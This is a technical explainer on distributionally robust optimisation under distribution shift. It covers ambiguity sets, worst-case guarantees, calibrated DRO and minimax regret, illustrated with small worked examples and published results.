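# Worst-case optimisation under distribution shift: robust learning when the test distribution is unknown

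## How a worst-case objective is set up

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way to train a statistical model, or make some other decision, when the data met in use may have a different distribution from the data at hand. This difference is called distribution shift. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. In DRO, the designer specifies a set of possible test distributions and looks for the model whose highest expected loss over that set is lowest. The idea grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1930s and 1940s. Operations researchers later applied it to stock levels and investment portfolios, and machine-learning researchers applied it to classifiers and other trained models.

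A worst-case method fixes its answer in advance. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Robust Processing and Learning*, a tutorial for engineers, by comparing two drivers in fog. An adaptive driver gauges the fog and adjusts the fog lights, while a robust driver keeps to a low speed however thick the fog is. The robust driver needs no new information on the road but arrives late on clear days.

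### Ordinary training

A model with parameters $\theta$ receives an input $x$ and predicts a label $y$. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is a number that scores how bad the prediction is; for a classifier the simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of the model under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

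With the 0–1 loss, risk is simply the error rate. Nobody observes $P$ itself, only $N$ examples from it, so ordinary training minimises the average loss over those examples:

$$\hat\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The average is the risk under the empirical distribution $\hat P_N$, which puts weight $1/N$ on each training example. ERM is justified because, under regularity conditions, this average converges to the true risk as $N$ grows, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the main survey of the field. With a finite sample, the chosen model still tends to perform worse on new data than on the sample, because the search favours models that happened to suit that sample. Statisticians call this overfitting, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's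 curse.

The empirical risk converges to the risk under $P$, the distribution that generated the training data. ERM therefore relies on test examples also coming from $P$. If they come from a different distribution $Q$, a low $R_P(\theta)$ does not bound $R_Q(\theta)$.

Suppose 90% of the recordings used to train a speech recogniser come from quiet rooms and 10% from the street. Model A gets 5% of the quiet recordings and 40% of the street recordings wrong, and model B gets 10% and 15% wrong. On the training mixture, A has risk $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.085$ and B has risk 0.105, so ERM selects A. A customer who records only in the street would then see a 40% error rate, when model B would have given 15%.

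### Three ways the data can change

Any joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ can be factored as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by which factor stays fixed.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on photographs of dogs and tested on drawings of dogs. The correct label is the same for both.

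If $P = \sum_g w_g P_g$ is a mixture of groups, the weights $w_g$ can change while the group distributions $P_g$ stay the same, as when a larger share of the speech recordings comes from the street. When the groups are the labels, this is usually called label shift. For example, a disease may become more common during an epidemic while its symptoms remain the same. The best predictor then changes too, since by Bayes' rule the disease is now more probable given the same symptoms.

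Lastly, the relation between input and label can change, which is called concept shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-signal controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. Once traffic patterns change, the same counts can be followed by very different traffic at the junction over the next few minutes, and the old data don't show this new relation.

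Real shifts mix these types. Covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that neither is enough alone for common tasks. In worst-case training, the designer describes a set of distributions instead of naming the one shift that will occur. Many of these descriptions implicitly exclude one or more of the three types.

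### The objective as a game

Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the ambiguity set, the set of test distributions that the method guards against. The DRO objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)],$$

where the supremum is the highest risk over the set, or the limit of the highest if no single distribution attains it. The formula reads from the inside out. For each model, find the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ under which it does worst; then choose the model for which that worst figure is lowest. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the empirical distribution, the objective is ERM again.

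In the speech example, suppose the share of street recordings can be any $w$ up to some cap. Model A has risk $0.05 + 0.35w$ and model B has risk $0.10 + 0.05w$. With a cap of 15%, the worst-case risks are 0.1025 for A and 0.1075 for B, so DRO selects A, as ERM did. With a cap of 20%, they are 0.12 and 0.11, so DRO selects B. The data and the candidate models are the same in both calculations, so the selection changes only because the cap in the definition of $\mathcal{U}$ is five percentage points higher.

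The objective is often pictured as a zero-sum game between a learner, who chooses $\theta$ to make the loss small, and an adversary, who chooses $Q$ from $\mathcal{U}$ to make it large. This picture goes back to Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), in which an experimenter chooses a decision rule and Nature chooses the true distribution. Wald conceded that the analogy is imperfect because we can hardly suppose that Nature wishes to maximise anyone's risk. He said only that acting as if it did was "perhaps not unreasonable" when its choice is unknown.

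Under fairly weak conditions, the adversary in this game has a single best choice, a mixture of the distributions in the set, and the worst-case solution is also the ordinary average-case solution for that mixture. Wald called it the least favourable a priori distribution, and this report calls it the least favourable mixture. With the 20% cap, it is the mixture with 20% street recordings. Model B does worse on this mixture than on any other allowed one, but still better than the other model does on it. Anyone who knew the least favourable mixture beforehand could run ERM on it instead of solving the game.

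### Four ambiguity sets

Most ambiguity sets contain every distribution within some radius of a reference distribution $\hat P$, which is usually the empirical distribution of the training data.

Divergence balls measure the departure from $\hat P$ by how unevenly $Q$ reweights it:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{ Q : \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\phi\Big(\tfrac{dQ}{d\hat P}\Big)\Big] \le r \Big\}.$$

Here $dQ/d\hat P$ is the factor by which $Q$ multiplies the weight of an example, and $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1) = 0$, so the divergence is zero when the weights are unchanged. The choice $\phi(s) = s\log s - s + 1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $(s-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$-divergence. Raising the share of street recordings from 10% to 20% gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.044 and a $\chi^2$-divergence of about 0.111. With either divergence, $Q$ can put no weight where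 $\hat P$ has none. The adversary can therefore make rare training examples common, but it cannot introduce drawings of dogs if the training set contains only photographs.

A transport ball lets the adversary move examples as well:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{Q : W_p(Q,\hat P) \le \rho\}, \qquad W_p(Q,\hat P) = \Big(\inf_{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[d(z,\hat z)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The quantity $W_p$ is the Wasserstein distance, $z = (x,y)$ is an example, $d$ is a distance between examples, and $\gamma$ runs over all ways of pairing the mass of $Q$ with the mass of $\hat P$. Kuhn and colleagues use the standard image of two piles of sand, where the distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other. With $p = 1$, moving 1% of the sand ten metres takes as much work as moving 10% of it one metre. The adversary can now produce inputs that appear nowhere in the training data. Which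 inputs it can reach depends on $d$. For example, a drawing of a dog may be close to a photograph of one in meaning but very far from it pixel by pixel.

Moment sets need no reference distribution. They contain every distribution that agrees with some known averages:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{Q : \mathbb{E}_Q[f(z)] \in \mathcal{F}\},$$

where $f$ might return the mean and the squares of the variables, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the range of values that the designer accepts. Markov's inequality from elementary probability is a worst case over such a set, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. If delivery times average 10 minutes, the chance of waiting 40 minutes or more is at most a quarter, and the adversary attains that figure with a distribution in which three deliveries in four take no time at all and the fourth takes exactly 40 minutes. Nobody who had seen a week of deliveries would believe it. Moment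 sets always contain implausible members of this kind, and knowing the moments perfectly does not remove them.

The last kind consists of all mixtures of a fixed list of groups:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{\sum_g w_g P_g : w_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g w_g = 1\Big\}.$$

The risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the group risks, so the adversary maximises it by putting all the weight on the group with the highest risk. The inner problem then reduces to $\max_g R_{P_g}(\theta)$. This approach, called group DRO, has no radius to tune, but someone has to define the groups and assign examples to them.

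Most of these sets include concept shift only under limited conditions. A transport ball covers it only if $d$ is finite between examples with different labels. Reweighting can change the relation between input and label only where the training data already contain similar inputs with different labels. A mixture of groups can change it only to the extent that the relation differs between groups.

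### The guarantee

Let $\theta^\star$ be a solution of the DRO problem and $V^\star$ its optimal value. If the real test distribution $Q_{\text{test}}$ lies in $\mathcal{U}$, then

$$R_{Q_{\text{test}}}(\theta^\star) \;\le\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} R_Q(\theta^\star) \;=\; V^\star.$$

The result follows because a supremum is at least as large as each member. It holds for any test distribution in the set, however that distribution came about. It does not imply that $\theta^\star$ is the best model for $Q_{\text{test}}$. For example, model B has a higher error rate than model A on the original training mixture, so a user whose data never shift would get more errors from model B without any benefit.

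The worst-case guarantee does not bound the risk under $Q_{\text{test}}$ if $Q_{\text{test}}$ lies outside $\mathcal{U}$. For example, with the street share capped at 20%, model B's risk is guaranteed to be at most 0.11. At a street share of 50% its risk is 0.125, which does not contradict the guarantee because 50% is above the cap.

If the designer picks the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\eta$, the bound holds with at least that probability. Much of the theory that Kuhn and colleagues review concerns how fast the radius can shrink as the sample grows. Those results deal with sampling error when the training and test data come from the same source; the survey expressly leaves out guarantees for a different target distribution. More data from the training source do not bring a shifted test distribution any closer, so a ball whose radius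 shrinks towards zero will eventually exclude it.

A larger $\mathcal{U}$ is more likely to contain the test distribution, but enlarging it can only raise $V^\star$. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution over the possible examples, the objective reduces to $\min_\theta \sup_z \ell(\theta; z)$, where the supremum is the loss on the worst single example. For a classifier with 0–1 loss, the adversary can pick an input and a label that the model gets wrong, so the worst-case error is 100% for every model. This bound is true but cannot rank the models. With the logarithmic loss and $K$ classes, the optimal model ignores the input and assigns probability $1/K$ to every class.

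Kuhn and colleagues report that an investor who guards against a transport ball of ever larger radius ends up splitting the capital equally among all available assets. A similar effect appears in image classification. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies classifiers that return a set of candidate classes meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. On images degraded by blur and similar corruptions, a sufficiently large ambiguity budget achieved that probability, but the sets grew towards the full list of classes.

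A set of candidate distributions generally bounds the risk more tightly when its members are closer together. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) works with a set of candidate label distributions for each input. If these sets contain the true distributions, the true risk lies between the lowest and highest risks the sets allow. The width of that interval is at most the average diameter of the sets, measured in total variation, times the range of the loss. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.) For an error rate, an average diameter of 0.05 means the interval is at most five percentage points wide, while a diameter of 1 allows it to run from 0 to 100%.

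### Four assumptions

The bound requires $\mathcal{U}$ to contain the deployment distribution. Training data alone cannot confirm this, and a suitable radius may not exist. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) constructs a case in which a decision maker estimates a distribution along a curve from 40 observations. The true distribution lies at a squared Wasserstein distance of 0.03396 from the estimate, while a misleading distribution that omits almost a third of the curve is closer, at 0.03329. Every transport ball wide enough to include the true distribution therefore includes the misleading one, and the adversary can use it. In the same example, a discrepancy that compares the internal geometry of two distributions separates the pair, so the shape of the set can matter as much as its size.

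Taking a maximum over distributions also assumes that a loss of 0.3 means the same thing under each of them. Some street recordings may contain words that no listener could make out. The street group then has a high error rate under every model, so the maximum falls on it and training focuses on errors that no model can avoid. One correction is to use regret, which subtracts the best risk achievable under each distribution from the model's risk. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) shows that this keeps the same game and changes only the zero point of Nature's payoff.

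The training data must cover the distributions the adversary can pick. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) proves that errors can be unavoidable when they do not. Take two distributions with the same inputs. Under one of them every label is 0. Under the other the label is 1 inside a region $S$ that holds a fraction $\eta$ of the inputs, and 0 elsewhere. Any predictor's two error rates add up to at least $\eta$, so one of them is at least $\eta/2$, although a person who knew which distribution applied could avoid every error. Data from the all-zero distribution contain no evidence of the alternative. A designer who puts both into $\mathcal{U}$ can equalise the error rates by having the model guess at random inside $S$, but cannot get the larger one below $\eta/2$. Having too few examples from a distribution also causes problems. If the training set has ten street recordings, their average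 loss is a poor estimate of the street risk, and a large network can memorise all ten.

Finally, training has to solve the resulting min-max problem. The inner problem searches over infinitely many candidate distributions. Duality often reduces it to a problem with finitely many variables, and for divergence balls that only reweight a finite sample, it is a finite convex programme. Constraints on higher moments, however, generally make it NP-hard. The outer problem, over the parameters of a neural network, is not convex, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach $\theta^\star$. If training stops at some other $\hat\theta$, the valid bound is the worst-case risk of $\hat\theta$, which may exceed $V^\star$. If the simulated adversary fails to find the true worst case, the risk computed at the end of training is too low to be a valid bound.

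### From Wald to machine learning

Wald's first paper on decision theory appeared in 1939. A University of St Andrews biography credits it with the principle of minimising the maximum risk, and notes disagreement over how much that principle owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (Wald, 1945) made the connection with game theory explicit. In Wald's 1950 book, the statistician knows only that the unknown distribution belongs to a given class, which later authors call an ambiguity set. Wald's problem differs from distribution shift in one large way, which is that his statistician observes data from the same distribution that determines the loss, while a learner under shift observes data from a different one.

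The minimax rule drew criticism early. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) restates the main complaint that the rule is extremely pessimistic, because it assumes each action will lead to its worst possible outcome, regardless of the evidence about which outcomes are plausible. Much of the later work tries to keep the worst case but take it over a smaller set.

Operations researchers set up the first of these objectives. In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand, and the field generally counts this as the first problem in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and guards against the worst parameter value in a set. It received little attention until several groups revived it in the late 1990s. Because it treats every value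 in the set alike, its answers were often too cautious, and that concern prompted work on sets of distributions instead. Most early work used moment sets, which are defined by properties such as the mean and variance. Transport balls appeared in 2007 and divergence balls around a data-based reference distribution in 2013. The user can shrink the radius of either kind of ball as evidence accumulates.

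Machine learning researchers arrived at the same objective in several ways. Some familiar regularisers, which are penalties added to the training loss to discourage overfitting, turned out to be equivalent to worst-case objectives. Adversarial training, which from 2015 trained networks on inputs altered to mislead them, is closely related, and group DRO followed in 2020. In November 2026 Chen and colleagues derived from a single transport formulation both group DRO and the minimisation of conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst fixed fraction of cases.

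## One predictor fitted to two sources, one of them noisy

If no model can avoid errors on a source, such as the unintelligible street recordings, that source can dominate a worst-case objective. A problem with one parameter and two data sources, small enough to solve by hand, shows how this affects the solution.

Suppose a single number $w$ has to predict the results that two laboratories report, and the loss is the squared error. The first laboratory always reports 0. The second reports values with mean 1 and variance $n$, for instance $1-\sqrt n$ and $1+\sqrt n$ equally often. The two risks are

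$$R_{\text{clean}}(w) = w^2, \qquad R_{\text{noisy}}(w) = (w-1)^2 + n.$$

The term $n$ is noise that no predictor can remove. Whatever its size, the best choice is $w=0$ for the first laboratory alone and $w=1$ for the second alone.

### The worst-case solution

As $w$ rises from 0 to 1, the risk on the clean source rises from 0 to 1 and the risk on the noisy source falls from $1+n$ to $n$. For $n$ between 0 and 1 the two curves cross, and the higher of the two risks is lowest at the crossing. Setting $w^2 = (w-1)^2+n$ gives

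$$w_{\text{DRO}} = \frac{1+n}{2}.$$

The table compares this with $w=1/2$, which ERM gives when both laboratories supply equally many results.

| Noise $n$ | DRO solution | Risk on either source under DRO | Clean risk at $w=1/2$ | Noisy risk at $w=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

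With $n=0.6$, DRO lowers the noisy risk by 0.21 compared with $w=1/2$ and raises the clean risk by 0.39. For $n\geq 1$, the DRO solution is $w=1$, the same as training on the noisy laboratory alone, so the clean data have no influence. The trade-off is especially poor near $w=1$, since moving from $w=0.9$ to $w=1$ lowers the noisy risk by 0.01 and raises the clean risk by 0.19.

If the noisy source has weight $\lambda$ and the clean source has weight $1-\lambda$, the average risk $(1-\lambda)w^2 + \lambda[(w-1)^2+n]$ is lowest at $w=\lambda$. The DRO solution, $w=(1+n)/2$, therefore minimises the average risk for the mixture with weight $(1+n)/2$ on the noisy source. Substituting $w=\lambda$ gives the lowest achievable risk on each mixture, $\lambda(1-\lambda)+\lambda n$. This is largest at $\lambda=(1+n)/2$, so that mixture is the least favourable.

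For any fixed $\lambda$, the solution does not depend on the noise. The noise affects DRO only through the choice of mixture. The adversary puts more weight on the noisy source because the losses there are high, even though the extra weight cannot reduce the noise.

Whether this is a fault depends on what $n$ represents. If the people behind the noisy source actually suffer a loss of $n$, a designer who cares most about the worst-off users may accept a large loss elsewhere to reduce theirs slightly. But if the second laboratory has a poor instrument and the quantity it measures is steady, nobody suffers that loss. The noisy risk then overstates the harm, and DRO sacrifices accuracy on the clean source to offset an error that exists only in the records.

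### Worst cases as averages, and averages as worst cases

For convex losses, the link between DRO and a reweighted average follows from standard duality theory. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) extends this link to the non-convex losses of neural networks and to infinite families of distributions.

The first concerns a finite list of distributions $P_1,\dots,P_K$. Let $w^\star$ be a local minimum of $\max_k R_{P_k}(w)$, and let every risk be differentiable there. Then there are non-negative weights $\lambda_k$, summing to one, for which

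$$\nabla \sum_k \lambda_k R_{P_k}(w^\star) = 0.$$

So $w^\star$ is a stationary point of the average loss on one mixture. If no weighted average of the $K$ risks' gradients at $w^\star$ were zero, some direction would reduce every risk, and a small step that way would lower the maximum, contradicting the assumption that $w^\star$ is a local minimum. In the laboratory example with $n=0.6$, the derivatives at $w=0.8$ are 1.6 for the clean source and −0.4 for the noisy one, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 make them cancel.

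The second theorem covers infinite families, provided they are tight, meaning that for any small $\epsilon$, one bounded region holds at least $1-\epsilon$ of the probability of every member. The family of all bell curves with unit variance is not tight, so mixtures of its members can spread ever more thinly along the whole line without converging to any distribution. Any family of image distributions is tight because pixel values are bounded. If the family is tight and the loss meets some smoothness conditions, a worst-case solution is again a stationary point of the average loss on a single distribution. That distribution is a limit of mixtures of the family's members and may not itself be such a mixture.

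The converse needs an extra ingredient. Słowik and Bottou introduce a calibration constant $r_P$ for each distribution and subtract it from the risk before taking the maximum:

$$\min_w \max_P \big( R_P(w) - r_P \big).$$

Their third theorem is that a local minimum $w^\star$ of the average loss on any mixture is also a local minimum of this calibrated problem, with constants $r_P = R_P(w^\star)$. With these constants, the maximum at $w^\star$ is zero. If a nearby point had a negative maximum, it would have a lower risk than $w^\star$ under every distribution, and hence on the mixture, so $w^\star$ would not be a local minimum there.

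In the laboratory example only the difference $d = r_{\text{noisy}} - r_{\text{clean}}$ matters, and the calibrated solution is

$$w = \frac{1+n-d}{2}.$$

As $d$ increases from $n-1$ to $n+1$, the solution moves from 1 to 0. Every number between 0 and 1 is therefore the worst-case solution for some pair of constants, and raising a source's constant has the same effect as lowering its weight in the mixture. Plain DRO sets $d=0$, whether or not the designer realises this is a choice.

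Choosing a robust objective amounts to choosing a training mixture, which limits what either side can claim in the long dispute over whether unfair models come from bad data or bad algorithms. No objective or mixture is right in every case, and Słowik and Bottou conclude that someone still has to decide which differences in performance between groups are acceptable.

### What changes when the loss is not convex

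The first two theorems deliver only a stationary point, which may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle of the average loss. With convex losses this makes no difference, since every stationary point is a global minimum. Without convexity it can matter, as Słowik and Bottou show with two functions of one variable,

$$C_1(w) = \tanh(1+w) + \epsilon w^2, \qquad C_2(w) = \tanh(1-w) + \epsilon w^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The larger of the two is lowest at $w=0$, where both equal about 0.76. The equal-weight average is indeed stationary there, but both functions curve downwards at that point, so it is a local maximum of the average. At $w=1$ the average is only about 0.48, while the larger of the two functions has risen to about 0.96. Gradient descent on the average would leave the worst-case solution at the first small disturbance.

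This matters because the usual DRO algorithms work by reweighting. A typical one starts with equal weights on the sources, trains on the weighted data, measures each source's calibrated risk and then shifts weight towards the sources where it is highest. In the simplest version, each round adds another copy of the worst source's data to the training set. In the laboratory example, with $n=0.6$ and a model trained to its optimum each round, the noisy source has the higher risk at $w=1/2$, $2/3$ and $3/4$. After three extra copies of its data, $w$ reaches $4/5$, where the risks are equal and the search stops.

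Such an algorithm cannot settle on a worst-case solution like the one in the tanh example. Słowik and Bottou think this situation is rare in large neural networks, because an earlier study that Bottou co-wrote found that the loss surface along training paths is nearly flat apart from a few directions that curve upwards. They call this "a safe bet", which is fair because they have empirical evidence but no proof. If they are right, running a reweighting algorithm for DRO differs little in practice from running ERM on a well-chosen mixture.

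### A classifier and a bad camera

Equalising the risks looks attractive in one example from the same paper. Słowik and Bottou fitted linear classifiers to an illustrative two-class problem in which a majority and a minority group need different decision boundaries. The ERM classifier was right for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while the DRO classifier was right for 83% and 82%.

The average of the two group accuracies rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but that average weights both groups equally. If the majority makes up more than about 63% of the population, ERM still classifies more people correctly overall. The case for DRO here depends on the view that 58% accuracy is unacceptable for anyone. That view is reasonable, but it does not follow from the loss function.

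Słowik and Bottou's second case is a thought experiment in which one of the training distributions comes from bad cameras or bad conditions, so its loss is higher than the others under any model. Plain DRO then amounts to training for that distribution alone. It makes small gains on the bad images but loses a massive amount of accuracy on all the others, until its results on them are about as bad. The same thing happens in the laboratory example near $n=1$. Calibration constants can stop the bad camera from dominating the maximum, though they say that the ideal solution is to fix the data collection.

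A designer can also use the constants to favour a group. People whose accent a voice assistant handles badly tend to stop using it, so the developer receives even less of their speech, and the gap widens with each round of training. A designer who foresees this may want to give such a group more weight than its current loss would justify. One version of group DRO for neural networks also accounts for group size, by adding a penalty that is smaller for groups with more training examples.

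Słowik and Bottou suggest one natural reference point for the constants, the best risk the model class can reach on each distribution alone,

$$r_P^\star = \min_w R_P(w).$$

The calibrated problem is then to find a single model that does nearly as well on every distribution as a model dedicated to that distribution. No single model can beat $r_P^\star$ on $P$, so DRO cannot help a group for which even the dedicated model is unacceptable. The paper therefore advises developers to train a model for each group separately first. If a result is too poor, the developer should look for the cause, such as too little data or an unsuitable model, before running DRO. After DRO, the paper recommends a trial deployment and a search through the worst-served cases for a group missing from the original list.

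### Minimax regret

In the same year that saw these constants proposed for fairness problems, or soon after, learning theorists took up the objective they lead to. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define the regret of a model $f$ from a class $\mathcal F$ under a distribution $P$ as

$$\text{Regret}_P(f) = R_P(f) - \inf_{f'\in\mathcal F} R_P(f'),$$

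and choose the model whose highest regret over the ambiguity set is lowest:

$$f_{\text{MRO}} \in \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\; \sup_{P\in\mathcal U} \text{Regret}_P(f).$$

In the laboratory example, the best achievable risks are 0 and $n$, so the regrets are $w^2$ and $(w-1)^2$. Because both laboratories must share one value of $w$, the worst regret is at least 1/4, which it reaches at $w=1/2$ for every $n$.

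Regret subtracts the loss of the best model in the class, and that loss can include more than noise. If the class contains only straight lines and one source follows a curve, the loss subtracted for that source also includes the error that even the best line makes from not fitting the curve.

Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two candidate estimates, 0.3 and 0.6. One source always produces 0.1. The other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The figures below use squared loss.

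| Estimate | Risk, steady source | Risk, coin | Regret, steady source | Regret, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO selects the estimate 0.6, whose worst risk is 0.26, over 0.3, whose worst risk is 0.29. Minimax regret selects 0.3, whose worst regret is 0.03, over 0.6, whose worst regret is 0.21. Most people would call 0.3 the better summary of the two sources, because it lies 0.2 away from both true means, while 0.6 lies 0.5 away from one of them. DRO selects 0.6 because the coin's variance makes up most of every risk measured on the coin.

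The method also comes with a bound for finite samples. Suppose the designer has $N$ examples from one training distribution, and every test distribution in the set is a reweighting of it by a factor of at most $B$. (In the speech-recognition example, moving from 10% street recordings to nothing but street recordings requires $B=10$.) For losses that lie between 0 and 1 and vary smoothly enough with the prediction, the model that minimises the worst regret on the sample satisfies, with high probability,

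$$\sup_{P}\text{Regret}_P(\hat f_{\text{MRO}}) \;\le\; \inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\sup_P \text{Regret}_P(f) + O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

The constant hidden in the last term depends on how rich the model class and the set of reweightings are. The bound is useful only if some model in the class has small regret everywhere, because the first term is the lowest worst-case regret any model in the class can reach.

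With squared loss and a convex model class, the worst regret is at most a constant multiple of that first term plus a term of order $B/N$. Quadrupling the sample then cuts the sampling term to a quarter, while the general bound's sampling term only halves. DRO does not share this improvement: Agarwal and Zhang construct a two-distribution problem, under the same conditions, in which the worst-case risk of the DRO solution exceeds its optimum by an amount of order $\sqrt{(\log N)/N}$. A model's measured risk fluctuates with the noise in the sample, but much of that fluctuation cancels in regret because regret is the difference between two models' risks on the same sample.

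Minimax regret and DRO also give different guarantees. If the test distributions are normal with the same mean and different variances, minimax regret bounds the risk on each one by its own variance plus a sampling term. DRO bounds the risk on all of them by the largest variance in the set, even for a source with hardly any noise.

### A case where the worst-case choice is better

Agarwal and Zhang also present a counterexample to their own method, in which three models have the following risks under two distributions. The value 0.01 replaces a small unspecified number in their paper.

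| Model | Risk under $P_1$ | Risk under $P_2$ | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| $f_2$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects $f_2$ and DRO selects $f_3$. Their risks are almost the same under $P_1$, but under $P_2$ the risk of $f_3$ is less than half that of $f_2$, so few designers would want $f_2$.

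Minimax regret's choice between $f_2$ and $f_3$ depends on whether $f_1$ is in the list. Neither method would ever select $f_1$, because it is always wrong under $P_2$, but its zero risk under $P_1$ sets the benchmark there. If $f_1$ is removed, the best risk under $P_1$ becomes 0.50. The worst regret of $f_2$ is still 0.50, now because of $P_2$, while that of $f_3$ falls to 0.01, so minimax regret switches to $f_3$. Removing $f_1$ does not change DRO's choice between the other two, because DRO compares each model only with fixed loss values.

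Real model classes often contain models like $f_1$ that fit one source extremely well and fail on the others. Agarwal and Zhang mention overfitting as a possible cause. Minimax regret is therefore a good correction when the sources differ mainly in noise and one model can perform close to the best on each, but it is much less convincing when the best models for the different sources have little in common.

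### The best achievable risk has to come from somewhere

In the laboratory example, the best achievable risk on the noisy source was $n$. In practice nobody knows this number, so the designer has to train a model on each source to estimate it.

A large network can memorise the training examples of a noisy source, noise included, and reach a loss near zero on them. If the designer uses that training loss to estimate the best achievable risk, all the constants are close to zero and the correction disappears, leaving plain DRO. Słowik and Bottou recommend measuring the dedicated model on validation or held-out data instead. For a small group, they suggest adding examples from other groups at a reduced weight and tuning that weight for performance on the small group.

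Computation is the other obstacle. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm simulates a repeated game between a learner and an adversary. In each round, the learner fits a model to the current mixture, and the adversary multiplies each distribution's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the model's regret on that distribution. The algorithm needs on the order of $N^2$ rounds to make the optimisation error as small as the sampling error, and each round requires a full training run.

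Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace these full runs with small updates. Their method keeps one reference model per source alongside the shared model. In each round, it draws one example from every source, improves each reference model on its own source, and then updates the shared model and the weights using the difference between the shared and reference models' losses. Early on, the reference models are poor, so the method underestimates the regrets. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bias fades quickly enough that, for convex risks, the optimisation error after $t$ rounds falls roughly as $1/\sqrt t$, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

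This method requires one extra model for every source. For long lists of sources, they mention using a single reference model for all of them, for instance the one with the lowest average risk. By the same reasoning as the converse theorem above, if the reference model minimises the average risk over the same model class, no other model in that class can have a lower risk on every source, so the reference model already solves the simplified problem. This is a serious weakness, because robust training could then return the average-case model. A reference from a different class, such as a smaller network, avoids this outcome, but its risks may be a poor guide to what the larger model could achieve.

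### Matching conditional expectations

*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that removes the noise without estimating how much there is. It starts from the usual reason for minimising squared loss. Let $h_0(x)$ be the average label among examples with input $x$. The squared loss of a predictor $h$ is its mean squared distance from $h_0$ plus the variance of the labels around $h_0$. For one distribution, that variance is a constant and does not affect the choice of $h$, but it varies across distributions and so affects which $h$ DRO selects.

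They give the adversary a different task. For each distribution $D$ it may choose a function $f$ of the input, and the predictor has to solve

$$\min_h \max_D \max_f \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\,2\,(Y-h(X))\,f(X) - f(X)^2\,\big].$$

The first term is large when $f$ is high wherever the predictor is systematically too low. Random noise contributes nothing to it because the noise averages to zero at every input. The second term stops the adversary from scaling $f$ up without limit. If $f$ is unrestricted, the adversary's best choice is $f = h_0-h$, and the value becomes the mean squared distance between $h$ and $h_0$.

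The laboratory example has no inputs, so $f$ is a single number for each source. The adversary's best choices are $-w$ for the clean source and $1-w$ for the noisy one. The two values are $w^2$ and $(1-w)^2$, and the solution is $w=1/2$. Hastings and colleagues prove that under squared loss their objective is equivalent to minimax regret, as long as the adversary can choose from a rich enough set of functions. Their method therefore reaches the same solution with less computation.

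The paper's first experiment is close to an extended version of the laboratory example. Half of the groups follow the curve $y=x^2$ with a lot of noise, and the other half follow $y=x^2+1$ with very little. With 50 groups of 100 examples each, DRO produced a curve near the lower, noisy one, while minimax regret and the new method both produced a curve halfway between the two. As the number of groups grew, minimax regret's running time rose noticeably, while the new method's stayed close to DRO's.

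The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and four groups defined by hair colour and gender. Every photograph in a group has the same label, so the groups contain no label noise of the kind the method addresses. Hastings and colleagues therefore replaced half of the labels in the two dark-haired groups with coin flips. They measured how far each method's accuracy on a group fell below the best achievable for that group.

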